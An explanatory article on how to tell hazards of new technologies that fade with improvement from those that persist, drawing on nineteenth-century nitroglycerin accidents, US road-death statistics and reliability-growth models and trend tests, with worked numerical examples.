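# Early-stage and persistent hazards of new technologies, and how to tell them apart

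## What early-stage and persistent hazards are

Most new technologies injure people, and many injure fewer people per use as designs, rules and skills improve. An early-stage hazard is one whose injury rate per use falls to a small fraction of its initial level as these improvements are made. A persistent hazard is one whose rate stays well above zero however long the technology is used and however much its makers improve it. People who mistake a persistent hazard for an early-stage one may wait years for an improvement that never comes, while people who make the opposite mistake may give up a technology that a few years of work would have made safe. Explosives had both kinds of hazard, and their history is long enough to trace each one.

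Nitroglycerin is an oily liquid discovered by the Italian chemist Ascanio Sobrero in 1847. Alfred Nobel turned it into a commercial blasting agent in the early 1860s. It was much stronger than black powder, and a knock could set it off. Nobel's own experiments killed several people, including his younger brother Emil, according to *Alfred Nobel’s life and work*. Accidents became deadlier once merchants began to ship the liquid. Linda Hall Library's *The Use of Black Powder and Nitroglycerine on the Transcontinental Railroad* describes three explosions in April 1866. On the 3rd, seventy crates blew up aboard the steamship European at Aspinwall in Panama, killing 50 people. On the 16th, a Wells Fargo employee in San Francisco took a hammer and chisel to a leaking crate, and 15 people died. Two days later, six workers died while moving nitroglycerin along the Central Pacific railway line in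 the Sierra Nevada. Other sources give different death counts. The magazine Invention & Technology puts the deaths in Panama at 60, while the treatise *Tri-Nitro-Glycerine, as Applied in the Hoosac Tunnel* puts them at 47 and those in San Francisco at eight.

Railways and steamship lines began refusing to carry nitroglycerin, and California banned its transport altogether. In July 1866 the U.S. Congress made it unlawful to carry nitroglycerin between states, or in from abroad, on any ship, train or wagon that took passengers. Other shipments had to travel in a metal vessel packed in plaster of Paris, with "Nitro-Glycerine, Dangerous" marked on the outside. Anyone who knowingly shipped it illegally was guilty of manslaughter if it killed someone, and faced at least two years in prison. The Central Pacific, which still had to tunnel through a granite summit, hired a chemist, James Howden, to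 make the explosive each day at Donner Pass from glycerin and acids, which could be transported with little risk. Nobel, meanwhile, made dynamite by mixing nitroglycerin with a fine sand called kieselguhr, which turned it into a paste that he could shape into rods. Lundström, in *Alfred Nobel's dynamite companies*, credits dynamite with making nitroglycerin easier to transport and handle, and counts 16 explosives factories founded in 14 countries within ten years.

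No comparable remedy was found for deliberate explosions. Crossland's *Perceptions and Realities of the Orsini Bomb, 1858-1896* traces decades of copies of a shrapnel bomb used in an 1858 attempt to kill Napoleon III, and finds that violent radicals still used its design as a reference after dynamite had arrived. Irish republicans, the Fenians, placed bombs in British public buildings, barracks and underground stations between 1881 and 1885. Colonel Vivian Majendie, the explosives expert who investigated them, laid the foundations of the forensic laboratory that worked on the 2017 Manchester bombing, according to The Conversation's *The first bomb disposal expert*. These individual cases show that deliberate harm with explosives has not disappeared in a century and a half, but not whether it has become rarer for each ton of explosive that industry makes.

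The forum post *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies* takes up the writer Kevin Kelly's distinction between Class 1 problems, which arise because a technology does not work perfectly, and Class 2 problems, which arise because it does. Examples are a crate that explodes in an office (Class 1) and a bomb in a station (Class 2). The two classes correspond only partly to early-stage and persistent hazards, respectively, because a machine can keep malfunctioning at a low, steady rate for as long as anyone runs it.

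### Hazard, exposure, rate and floor

A hazard is a condition or property that can cause harm, such as an unstable liquid in a leaking crate. Exposure is the amount of use during which the harm could occur, such as the number of crates shipped or miles driven. The accident rate is the number of harmful events divided by the exposure. If the exposure is unknown, a count of accidents is little help in judging how dangerous something is. In a written answer printed in Hansard's *Use of Saxonite for Blasting Purposes*, the British Home Secretary reported 301 accidents in the use of explosives in 1904, with 39 deaths. Fifteen of the accidents, about one in twenty, involved an explosive called Saxonite. He added that no statistics existed on how much of each explosive blasters used, so nobody could tell how Saxonite's accident rate compared with that of its rivals. Saxonite would have been far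 more dangerous than they were if it accounted for a fiftieth of the blasting, and far safer if it accounted for a fifth.

A floor is the level at which a falling accident rate stops falling. Machines under test often have one. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a paper by the NASA engineer Jones on how failure rates change during development, examines 14 failure records, most of them from US military handbooks. In ten records, the failure rate fell but was still substantial at the end, at between 2.4 and 53 per cent of its starting level and 17 per cent on average. In the other four, it rose to between two and five times its starting level. The percentages are rough because the starting rate in the largest record is based on a single failure, and because Jones divided all failures to date by all time to date, so his final rates include the early failures.

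Three of the courses that a rate can take over time fit one formula:

rate(t) = F + (R − F) × 2^(−t/h)

R is the starting rate, F is the floor, and h is the time it takes for the rate's excess over the floor to halve. If F is zero, the rate falls towards zero, as it does for a pure early-stage hazard. If F is between zero and R, the rate falls and then levels off. If F equals R, the rate is constant from the start. The formula does not cover the remaining course, in which the rate is low for years and then rises because the harm is delayed, accumulates, or shows only with wide use. The forum post on classifying negative effects has a category for such hazards, effects that cause no trouble at small scale but a great deal at large scale.

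Early on, these courses can look alike. Suppose two hypothetical machines both begin at 100 accidents per million hours of use. The first machine's rate halves every five years and has no floor. The second has a floor of 17, and its excess over that floor halves every four years. After five years the rates are 50 and 52, a difference too small for an ordinary accident record to reveal. After twenty years they are about 6 and 20, and the second machine's rate will hardly fall any further.

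### The bathtub curve

The bathtub curve is reliability engineers' standard picture of failure over time. The failure rate starts high, drops, stays flat for a long stretch and finally climbs. The early failures come from faulty parts and unforeseen design mistakes. Failures in the flat stretch happen by chance, when an unusual stress exceeds the strength of a sound part. The final climb comes from wear and ageing. Jones, drawing on an earlier text, says that more than two-thirds of systems have the early failures and the flat stretch but no wear-out period.

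The vertical axis shows what engineers call the hazard rate (a different use of "hazard" from the one above). This is the chance that a device that has survived to a given age will fail in the next short interval. It describes a population of devices, since a single device works until it breaks. The rate can fall without any device getting better. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 pumps have a cracked seal and fail within the first month, while the other 950 fail at one per cent a month. About six pumps in a hundred fail in the first month, but only one in a hundred of the remaining pumps fails in the second, because the pumps with cracked seals are already gone.

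The curve is only a loose analogy for a whole technology, whose troubles may not pass with infancy. It plots failure rate against the age of a device, whereas a technology's history runs in calendar time, and new models with new mistakes enter service while old ones are still running. The software company PTC's *Failure Rate Variation with Time* confines the curve to items that nobody repairs or that a repair returns to as-new condition, and *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, has a separate entry for the failure rate of repairable systems. A technology is more like a repairable system that its owners keep altering. It also does not wear out as a bearing does. When its accident rate rises late in its history, the cause may be an ageing fleet, but it may equally be a new use, a larger scale or a harm with a long delay.

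### What "persistent" can mean

Calling a hazard persistent can mean that its rate does not fall, or, more modestly, that the rate falls but levels off above zero. It can also mean that total harm does not fall. Total harm is the rate multiplied by the exposure, so it can hold steady or grow while the rate drops. If the rate falls by four-fifths and use grows tenfold, twice as many people get hurt as before. A manufacturer citing the lower rate and a hospital citing its number of injured patients can both be right, yet disagree about whether the hazard is persistent because they mean different things by the word.

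British explosives statistics show how much these claims can differ. The UK Parliament's *Explosives Act 1875* regulated the making, keeping, selling, carrying and importing of explosives. Hopler (2006), in *Journal*, reprinted the official report on how the Act worked in 1903. Five people had died making explosives that year, against an average of 6.4 for the decade, and the average had dropped greatly since the Act even though output had grown greatly. Since deaths fell while exposure rose, the death rate must have fallen faster than the number of deaths. *Accidents Avoided* (1923), a cable from London in the Evening Post, reported the first year in the history of the inspections without a fatal accident in any factory under the Act. The decline is clear, though one year without a fatal accident does not prove a floor of zero.

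According to the 1903 report, fatal accidents with explosives outside the Act's reach appeared to increase as the trade grew. The 1923 cable reported 52 deaths from illegal manufacture and in conditions that the Act did not cover. Total harm therefore persisted, but the published figures do not show whether deaths rose in step with the trade, which would mean a constant rate, or more slowly, which would mean a falling one.

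### Fading by itself and fading through work

Cracked seals drop out of a population of pumps without anyone's effort, but hazards in the history of explosives rarely faded that way. Liquid nitroglycerin did not become safer with time on the market. Scientific American's *Explosive Compounds for Engineering Purposes* blamed the disasters partly on the evident instability of the commercial product, and the remedy was to sell a different product. Jones similarly argues that a machine's failure rate falls under test because engineers run the system until it fails, find the cause and redesign the part. He expects no such fall where a test only measures the rate, though he did not establish that this explains the four records that got worse. A forecast that a hazard will fade is therefore usually a forecast that particular people will keep finding and removing causes, and its reliability depends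 on how strong their reasons are for doing so.

The work can also act on different terms of the fraction. Dynamite lowered the chance that a given shipment would explode. California's ban stopped the shipments without making them any safer, so the explosions would have returned if the legislature had repealed it before dynamite arrived. Dynamite also moved some of the danger to factories, because its makers still had to produce nitroglycerin first. Explosions destroyed Nobel's first American nitroglycerin factory, at Little Ferry in New Jersey, after three years. In Britain, inspection brought factory deaths down, along with improvements that managers, by the official account, often made unprompted. The contrast with accidents outside the Act, which involved the same substances in the same decades, suggests that this effort mattered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because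 a factory has walls, a fixed routine and a manager, and a quarry face or an illegal workshop may have none of these.

### Learning from accidents and anticipating them

All of this assumes that accidents happen and that people survive to study them. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history and philosophy of progress, distinguished operational safety from development safety in the discussion below *How can we classify negative effects of new technologies*. Operational safety concerns harms that are already occurring, so people can learn from experience, try remedies and watch the figures improve. Development safety concerns technology that does not exist yet, so people have to rely on theoretical models of the harm or small trials before release. *Draft for comment*, an essay for the website The Roots of Progress, has examples of both: car crashes and industrial accidents as present hazards,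 and genetic engineering and AI as future technologies that may threaten the human race.

Crawford's distinction between development safety and operational safety is based on the evidence available, and is separate from the distinction between early-stage and persistent hazards. Transit explosions were a problem of development safety before anyone shipped nitroglycerin. They were a problem of operational safety by the end of April 1866, when about 70 people had died and legislators knew what to forbid. They were an early-stage hazard throughout. When a hazard's first accident could be far larger than these, learning from experience is not an acceptable plan, and somebody has to judge what kind of hazard it is before there is a record of accidents.

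The tests for telling the two kinds apart start with those that use a record of past harm and move towards those that rely on reasoning without one. The first step is to decide which harm to count and what exposure to divide it by, since road deaths can look like a success or a failure depending on that choice. The statistics of reliability growth then help to establish whether the rate is really falling and whether it levels off. If it has fallen, the next questions are what caused the fall and whether the improvement would last if that cause went away. After that comes the mechanism of the harm, and whether engineers can remove its source or whether the source is the same property that makes the technology useful. Even when the record is good, a new harm may still be on its way or an old one may be returning. Where accidents have been few or absent, the question is how much near misses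 and reasoning about causes can establish. Artificial intelligence requires all of these tests together, because some of its harms have a record and others have none. People will have to make decisions about it before they have every answer, so the last question is how to act in the meantime. That depends partly on whether a risk builds up year after year or exists only during a transition from one condition to another.

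## Choosing what to count, with road deaths as the example

Motor vehicle crashes killed 36 people in the United States in 1900 and about 36,640 in 2025, a thousand times as many. But deaths per mile driven fell by 97 per cent between those years. Whether driving was an early-stage hazard can therefore depend on which measure we choose.

The American record suits this exercise because it is long and allows several measures. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900 - 2024* (2026) gives deaths, vehicle miles and registered vehicles for each of those years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) adds estimates for the latest full year. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) gives deaths per head of population from 1975 onwards.

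| Year | Deaths | Per 100 million vehicle miles | Per 100,000 registered vehicles | Per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 36.0 | 450 | 0.05 |
| 1909 | 1,174 | 45.3 | 376 | 1.3 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.0 | 118 | 16 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.0 | 126 | 29 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 4.41 | 46.8 | 26 |
| 2000 | 41,945 | 1.53 | 18.9 | 14.9 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 | 12.3 | 10.8 |

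For years before 1975, the last column is FHWA's death count divided by the population that year, which was about 76 million in 1900, 90 million in 1909, 112 million in 1923, 129 million in 1937 and 210 million in 1972. The vehicle and population rates for 2025 use 2024 totals of vehicles and people, so they are probably a little too high.

### Early mileage and rival counts

The death rate per mile dropped from 36.0 in 1900 to 22.9 in 1904, then nearly doubled to 45.3 in 1909, and did not return to its 1904 level until 1922. Someone with the figures up to 1909 could reasonably have concluded that cars were becoming more dangerous as more people used them.

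Nobody had these figures in 1909, however. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, 1923 was the first year for which anyone estimated the miles driven, so the mileages for earlier years are reconstructions. Divided by the number of vehicles, they imply that the average vehicle covered about 13,600 miles in 1904 and 8,300 in 1909, against 11,100 in 2024. It is hard to believe that motorists drove further on the roads of 1904 than they do now. If the cars of 1904 had covered 8,300 miles each, like those of 1909, the rate for 1904 would have been about 37, and the rise to 45 would have been a fifth rather than a doubling. The rate probably did rise, but the size of the rise depends heavily on a guess about mileage. The figure for 1900 is even less reliable, because with only 36 deaths, chance alone could have moved it by a third in either direction.

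Modern counts also differ in which deaths they include. Federal statisticians count a death if it follows a crash on a public road within 30 days. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit organisation, allows 100 days and includes private roads such as driveways and parking lots, as it explains in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. It estimates 18,460 deaths for that half-year. FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a federal estimate of 16,750 for the same six months. Both organisations found a fall of 2 to 2.5 per cent from the year before. Comparing the Council's count for the first half of 2025 with the federal count for the first half of 2026 would wrongly suggest a fall of 11 per cent.

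FHWA's table also has a smaller break of this kind, because the 30-day limit applies only from 1976. For 1975 the table gives 45,500 deaths, while IIHS, using the federal census of fatal crashes, gives 44,525. A 2 per cent break hardly matters in a series that falls by 97 per cent, but it could create or hide a trend over two or three years. Seasonal variation can do the same. In 2025 the rate per mile was 1.05 in the first quarter and 1.15 in the last, so the rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 is comparable with the first half of 2025, not with the whole year.

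### Three answers from one record

Measured per mile, driving looks like an early-stage hazard. The death rate in 2025 was about one thirty-third of its 1900 level and about one forty-first of its 1909 peak. Even if the reconstructed mileages are wrong by half, the rate has fallen nineteenfold since 1923. It has not gone below its 2014 level of 1.08, so it may have reached a floor, but checking this would require a test of the trend.

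Counting total deaths leads to the opposite conclusion, that the danger has persisted for ninety years. About as many Americans died on the roads in 2025 as in 1936, when 36,126 did. The rate per mile fell to a thirteenth of its 1936 level, but the miles driven grew thirteenfold, from 252 billion to about 3,324 billion. In between, deaths rose to 55,600 in 1972 and fell to 32,479 in 2011. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) recorded the sixteenth quarterly fall in a row in the first quarter of 2026. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that the decline slowed to 0.2 per cent in the second quarter.

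Deaths per head took a third course, rising for decades and then falling. The reason is clear from a simple identity:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

In all of 1900, Americans drove a little over one mile per person. By 1937 they drove about 2,100. Deaths per mile fell by three-fifths over that time, but driving per person rose 1,600-fold, so deaths per person reached their highest level on record, at 29 per 100,000 (30.8 by the National Safety Council's wider count). From 1937 to 2024, miles per person grew only 4.6-fold, to about 9,700, while deaths per mile fell to a twelfth of their 1937 level. Deaths per person therefore fell by three-fifths, mostly after 1972.

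The measures diverged most during the Second World War. Between 1941 and 1943 deaths fell by 40 per cent, from 38,142 to 22,727, but miles driven fell by 38 per cent, so the rate per mile hardly changed, from 11.4 to 10.9. Deaths per registered vehicle fell by a third because many owners kept their cars but drove them less. A reader who had only the vehicle rate would have thought driving had become much safer, when almost all of the improvement came from people driving less. The same reader would have underestimated how much more dangerous each mile became in 2020, when Americans drove 11 per cent fewer miles than in 2019 but deaths rose by 7 per cent, so the rate per mile rose by about a fifth.

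Deaths per mile is the best of these measures for deciding what kind of hazard driving is, because it is closest to harm per use. A health department comparing road crashes with heart disease would need deaths per person instead.

None of these measures accounts for the horse-drawn traffic that cars replaced. FHWA's series counts deaths in motor traffic but not deaths caused by horses and wagons. Some of the added motor deaths must have replaced those older deaths, so the thousandfold rise in motor deaths since 1900 overstates how much more dangerous the roads became. A fair comparison would need deaths and miles traveled for horse-drawn vehicles, counted by the same rules as the motor figures.

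### Smeed's law

In 1949 the British statistician Reuben Smeed found a pattern in the road deaths of twenty countries. If D is the number of deaths in a year, n the number of registered vehicles and p the population, then approximately

D = 0.0003 × (n × p²)^(1/3)

Dividing both sides by p gives deaths per head, and dividing them by n gives deaths per vehicle:

D/p = 0.0003 × (n/p)^(1/3)

D/n = 0.0003 × (p/n)^(2/3)

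If the number of vehicles grows eightfold while the population stays the same, the law predicts that total deaths and deaths per head will double, while deaths per vehicle will fall to a quarter of their earlier level. A country that followed the law would see the hazard shrink each year if it counted deaths per vehicle, and grow each year if it counted deaths per head.

Smeed attributed the pattern to psychology. He thought people use better cars and roads to drive more recklessly until deaths reach the most that the public will tolerate, and then take more care. If he was right, engineers could never make much lasting difference to deaths per head, and the danger would be persistent for reasons that had little to do with machinery.

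In 2024 the United States had 297.5 million vehicles and 340.1 million people. The cube root of the number of vehicles times the square of the population is about 325 million, and 0.0003 times that is roughly 97,600 deaths. The actual number was 39,254. The same calculation gives about 52,000 deaths for 1972, close to the actual 55,600, but about 24,000 for 1937, far below the actual 37,819. The law therefore did not fit the country consistently even before 1972, but after that it also got the direction of change wrong. Vehicles per person rose by about half between 1972 and 2024, which should have raised deaths per head by about 16 per cent, but deaths per head fell by more than half. In the Australian state of Victoria, deaths fell from about 1,000 in 1970 to under 300 in 2009 while both the population and the number of vehicles grew.

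The geographer John Adams defended the law in 1995, arguing that it still described the differences among 62 countries and broad trends over long periods. That may be true, but it is a more limited claim. Smeed fitted his curve mainly by comparing countries, so it summarises how heavily and lightly motorised places differ at a given time. It need not predict what will happen in one country as its roads, cars and laws change. A forecaster who used it that way in 1972 would have expected deaths per head to keep rising.

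### Splitting the total

An overall rate averages over people who face different dangers. The next table divides IIHS's count of deaths in each group by the total miles driven by all vehicles. It gives deaths per billion miles because some of the groups are small.

| People killed | 1975 | 2009 | 2024 | Change, 2009 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants of cars and other passenger vehicles | 23.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 | −12% |
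| Pedestrians | 5.7 | 1.4 | 2.1 | +56% |
| Motorcyclists | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | +26% |
| Bicyclists | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | +55% |
| Everyone | 33.5 | 11.4 | 11.9 | +5% |

From 2009 to 2024 the death rate for people inside passenger vehicles kept falling while the rates for people outside them rose, so the overall rate barely changed. Someone looking only at the overall rate could conclude that the hazard had reached its lowest level. Before 2009 every group's rate had fallen, though motorcyclists' fell much less than the others', so a single figure for the whole period would also have hidden the later rise among people outside passenger vehicles.

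Pedestrian deaths fell from 7,516 in 1975 to 4,109 in 2009, the lowest in the series, and then climbed to 7,593 in 2022. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2025), from the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road-safety offices, reports that pedestrian deaths rose 80 per cent between 2009 and 2023, while all other traffic deaths rose 13 per cent. Starting from the 2009 low exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Pedestrian deaths in 2024 were slightly lower than in 1975.

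Pedestrian deaths have been falling again since 2022. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) estimates 6,529 in 2025, 8 per cent fewer than in 2024. GHSA's *U.S. Pedestrian Deaths Fall for Third Straight Year* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure of 6,732, reported by state offices, which is still 5 per cent above the 2019 level. Deaths per 100,000 people dropped below 2.0 for the first time since before the pandemic, according to GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026). On the federal estimate, three years of decline have reversed less than a third of the rise from 2009 to 2022, and it is too early to say whether the decline will last.

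Even a count of pedestrian deaths combines different hazards. GHSA reported that between 2010 and 2023, pedestrian deaths rose by 28 per cent in daylight, from 1,092 to 1,396, and by 84 per cent after dark. About 15 per cent of the pedestrians killed in 2024 died on freeways and interstates, and some of these were stranded motorists or tow-truck drivers. They faced very different dangers from someone crossing a city street at night, and a measure that protects one group may do nothing for the other.

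NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) estimates that 71,290 pedestrians were injured in 2017 and 71,635 in 2024, almost no change, while deaths rose by 17 per cent. Either collisions became more deadly or a smaller share of minor injuries appeared in the police reports that NHTSA samples. An analyst who counted only injuries would have missed the increase in deaths.

Trends also differ by type of crash. Over the ten years to 2024, deaths in collisions between motor vehicles rose by 20 per cent, while deaths from hitting fixed objects and from incidents with no collision fell, according to the National Safety Council's *Deaths by Type of Incident*. Changes also vary by age. From 1975 to 2024, deaths per head fell by 80 per cent among children of 12 and under but by only 27 per cent among people aged 35 to 69, according to IIHS. A change in the total can also come mostly from one type of road. NHTSA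 estimates that 2,614 fewer people died in 2025 than in 2024, and urban arterials, the main roads of towns and cities, accounted for 1,843 of that reduction. Deaths in rural areas fell by only 2 per cent.

### Rules for choosing and splitting

The denominator should measure the activity that creates the danger and grow when people do more of it. The number of registered vehicles failed this requirement in 1943 because a parked car counts as much as a moving one. Miles driven meet the requirement but don't account for speed. If cars become twice as fast and deaths per mile halve, an hour at the wheel is exactly as dangerous as before. When a technology is getting faster, calculating deaths per hour as well is useful for checking whether both rates have fallen.

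The denominator should also measure the exposure of the people at risk. Vehicle miles do this well for drivers but poorly for pedestrians, whose exposure depends on how far they walk, where, and at what time of day. The 56 per cent rise in the pedestrian rate could reflect more dangerous streets or more walking along the same streets, and vehicle mileage can't show which. Without the right denominator, analysts should present the rate as rough and avoid drawing precise conclusions from it.

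The numerator and denominator should each keep the same definition throughout the series. If part of the series is a later reconstruction, as mileage before 1923 is, the analyst should try other plausible values and check which conclusions still hold. For American roads, the long fall easily holds, but the doubling after 1904 does not.

Before testing a trend, the analyst should split the hazard wherever victims have different protection or are harmed in different ways, as with people inside a car and people in front of it. The analyst should also split it by type of use, because a change in the mix can move the average even if the rate for each type stays the same. Suppose that country roads have 2 deaths per 100 million miles and motorways have 0.5, and that drivers divide their miles equally between them. The overall rate is 1.25. If drivers then do four-fifths of their miles on motorways,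 the overall rate drops to 0.8, a fall of 36 per cent, although neither kind of road has become safer. The fall is real for the population and may well last, but it is not evidence that anyone is getting better at preventing crashes on either kind of road.

The definition of a category can change. Since 2022 the federal crash census has counted riders of motorized bicycles as cyclists instead of motorists, which may explain part of the recent rise in cyclist deaths. Categories are also best chosen before looking at their trends, since among fifty categories a few will rise sharply by luck. Each category must be large enough to support a conclusion. NHTSA estimated that deaths in Hawaii rose 26 per cent in 2025, from 102 to 129, then fell 47 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, from 36 to 19. Swings of that size are common in small counts. The 8 per cent fall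 in pedestrian deaths across the country, from 7,080 to 6,529, is a much smaller percentage change but is much less likely to be due to chance.

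## Testing whether the accident rate is falling and where it levels off

An accident rate can fall by chance, and a real decline can stop. Engineers who test new machines have dealt with both problems for decades. They have a standard model of a falling failure rate and tests for whether a fall is larger than chance would produce. These methods require only failure times, so they can also be used for accidents if several assumptions hold.

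### How testing lowers a failure rate

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find, explain and design out its failures. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons programmes, distinguishes a repair from a fix. A repair replaces the broken part with an identical one, so the machine is as likely to fail as before. Reliability grows only through fixes, which change the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate and maintain the machine. After each fix, engineers run the machine again to check that it worked and to expose the next failure.

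This work usually leaves some failures behind. Engineers may decide not to fix some causes, for example those in bought-in parts, and a fix rarely removes a cause completely. If R is the starting failure rate, m is the share of R that comes from causes engineers will fix once they appear, and d is the average fraction of each cause's rate that a fix removes, the lowest rate the programme can reach is

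F = R × (1 − m × d)

If engineers are willing to fix the causes of 90 per cent of failures, and each fix cuts the failure rate from its cause by 70 per cent, the overall rate can fall no lower than 37 per cent of its starting value. A real programme may never reach that level, because frequent causes tend to appear early and a rare one may not appear before testing ends.

The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) reports that a standard the Department of Defense cancelled in 1998 presumed that about 70 per cent of a system's reliability would come from growth during testing, and only 30 per cent from the original design. Critics thought this approach was too reactive.

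### The Duane plot and the Crow-AMSAA model

In 1964 the engineer James Duane examined failures of generators, hydro-mechanical devices and jet engines. For each he divided the number of failures so far, N(t), by the running time so far, t, and plotted this cumulative failure rate against t with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line:

ln(N(t)/t) = ln λ − α ln t

The slope α is the growth rate. If α is 0.5, the cumulative rate halves each time the running time quadruples.

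Duane's line gives no way to judge whether a slope might be due to chance. Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), therefore turned it into a probability model, which ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* derives. Failures arrive at random and independently of one another, and the expected number by time t is

N(t) = λt^β, where β = 1 − α

The current failure rate is the slope of that curve:

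rate(t) = λβt^(β−1)

The accident rate is falling if the shape parameter β is below 1, constant if it is 1, and rising if it is above 1. The scale parameter λ depends on the units of time. β also equals the current rate divided by the cumulative rate, so a machine with a β of 0.5 is now failing half as often as it has on average since the start.

The usual estimate of β is the value that makes the observed failure times most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. For n failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a record that ends at time T, it is

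β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

and λ is then n/T^β. A failure soon after the start adds a large term to the sum and lowers β, while a failure near the end adds almost nothing. ReliaWiki applies the formula to a prototype that failed 22 times in 620 hours while engineers changed its design. The estimate of β is 0.61, and the rate at the end is one failure per 46 hours, compared with an average of one per 28 hours over the whole test.

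When β is below 1, the rate in the model keeps falling towards zero for as long as the test runs. The Department of Defense points out that this conflicts with the fact that causes nobody fixes go on producing failures at a steady rate. The model is therefore useful for establishing that a rate is falling, but not for finding where it will level off.

### Two tests for a trend

The estimated β for a machine with a constant failure rate will almost never be exactly 1, because chance spreads its failures unevenly. *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 1998) examines the two most popular tests of whether an apparent trend is more than chance variation.

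The Laplace test compares the average failure time with the midpoint of the record. If the rate is constant the two should be close, and if it is falling, most failures come early and the average is below the midpoint. The statistic is

L = (Σtᵢ − kT/2) / (T√(k/12))

Here k is the number of failures, n, unless observation stopped at a failure. In that case the last failure marks the end of the record, so the analyst leaves it out of the sum and k is n − 1. When the rate is constant, L approximately follows the standard normal distribution and is below −1.64 about 5 per cent of the time. Analysts testing for a falling rate therefore usually take a value below −1.64 as evidence of one.

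The other test appears in US military handbooks and uses the same sum as the estimate of β:

χ² = 2 Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

When the rate is constant, the χ² statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, and a falling rate makes it larger. For ReliaWiki's prototype, L is −2.8 and χ² is 71.6, which is above the 5 per cent critical value of 58.1. Both results are evidence that the prototype improved.

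In their simulations, Kvaløy and Lindqvist found the Laplace test better at detecting a rate that changes exponentially with time, and the chi-squared test better for a rate that follows Crow's power law. Both could miss a rate that falls and later rises, as in the bathtub curve, because the early and late failures partly cancel out. A third test, based on the Anderson-Darling statistic, detected that pattern most often.

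### A worked example with ten failures

Crow illustrated his methods with 56 failures in 400 hours of testing, and the Department of Defense reprints the full set. The table gives the first ten. Suppose observation stopped at the tenth, at 56.4 hours.

| Failure | Time t (hours) | Cumulative rate (per hour) | ln(56.4/t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.429 | 4.389 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.541 | 2.724 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 0.227 | 1.452 |
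| 4 | 15.0 | 0.267 | 1.324 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 0.284 | 1.165 |
| 6 | 25.3 | 0.237 | 0.802 |
| 7 | 47.5 | 0.147 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 54.0 | 0.148 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 54.5 | 0.165 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 56.4 | 0.177 | 0 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate of β shows a much weaker improvement than the fall in the cumulative rate from 1.43 to 0.18 suggests. The last column adds up to 12.1, so the estimate is 10/12.1, or 0.83. A straight line through the ten points on a Duane plot has a slope of −0.49, implying a β of 0.51. The line is steeper mainly because the first point, which rests on a single failure, pulls up its left end.

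For the Laplace test, the first nine times add up to 231.5 hours, compared with 253.8 expected if the rate is constant. Dividing the difference of −22.3 by 56.4 × √(9/12), which is 48.8, gives an L of −0.46. About a third of machines with a constant rate would have a value at least this low. The chi-squared statistic is twice 12.1, or 24.2, on 18 degrees of freedom, which is below the 5 per cent critical value of 28.9. About 15 per cent of machines with a constant rate would have a value at least this high.

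The estimate suggests improvement, but the 90 per cent confidence interval for β runs from 0.39 to 1.19, so the evidence can't rule out either a constant rate or a steep fall. Minitab's *What is a trend test?* advises using the constant-rate model when a test does not reject it, because it is simpler. That is reasonable when planning a stock of spare parts, but someone judging a hazard should say that the trend is unknown.

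A single event can matter a lot in such a short record. If the first failure had come after 4 minutes instead of 42, the chi-squared statistic would have been 28.9, just enough to reach the critical value. The Laplace statistic would hardly have changed, because moving one failure by 38 minutes has little effect on an average of about 26 hours.

The tests become more sensitive only slowly as failures accumulate. If the true β is 0.5, ten failures give the chi-squared test about a 70 per cent chance of detecting the fall. If it is 0.83, the chance is only 16 per cent, and it takes about 170 failures to raise it to 80 per cent. Engineers can collect that many failures from a prototype, but serious accidents do too much harm to collect in such numbers. When there have been few or none, people need other kinds of evidence.

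### Jones's two-phase model

Jones, in *Modeling Reliability Growth*, a presentation to the Reliability and Maintainability Symposium in January 2025, argued that most test records do not follow an endless power-law decline. In his model, a machine has a short burst of early failures and then fails at a constant rate. If E is the number of extra early failures and F is the constant rate, the cumulative rate after the burst is

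N(t)/t = F + E/t

To test this, Jones took the last cumulative rate in each of his 14 data sets as F, subtracted it from the earlier values, and measured how fast the remainder fell. If the model is right, it should fall in proportion to 1/t, an exponent of 1. Ten of the 14 records improved, ending on average at 17 per cent of their first rate, and nine of those ten had exponents between 0.93 and 1.18. The burst lasted about six failures on average and, in most records, took up between a quarter and a half of the test.

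These results support the idea that a falling rate usually levels off above zero, but less strongly than they first appear to. The first value of a cumulative rate is one divided by the time of the first failure, which is largely a matter of luck. A machine whose rate never changes still has a 63 per cent chance of ending with a lower cumulative rate than its first. Among 14 such machines, about nine would therefore seem to improve, and Jones found ten. The size of the falls is better evidence, because only one or two of 14 constant-rate machines should end below a tenth of their first value, and five of Jones's records did.

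However, nine of the 14 records end at nearly the same cumulative rate, between 0.68 and 0.87, although their first values range from 0.15 to 12.5. These nine include all four records that got worse. Whether one of the nine counts as improving or worsening depends mostly on when its first failure happened.

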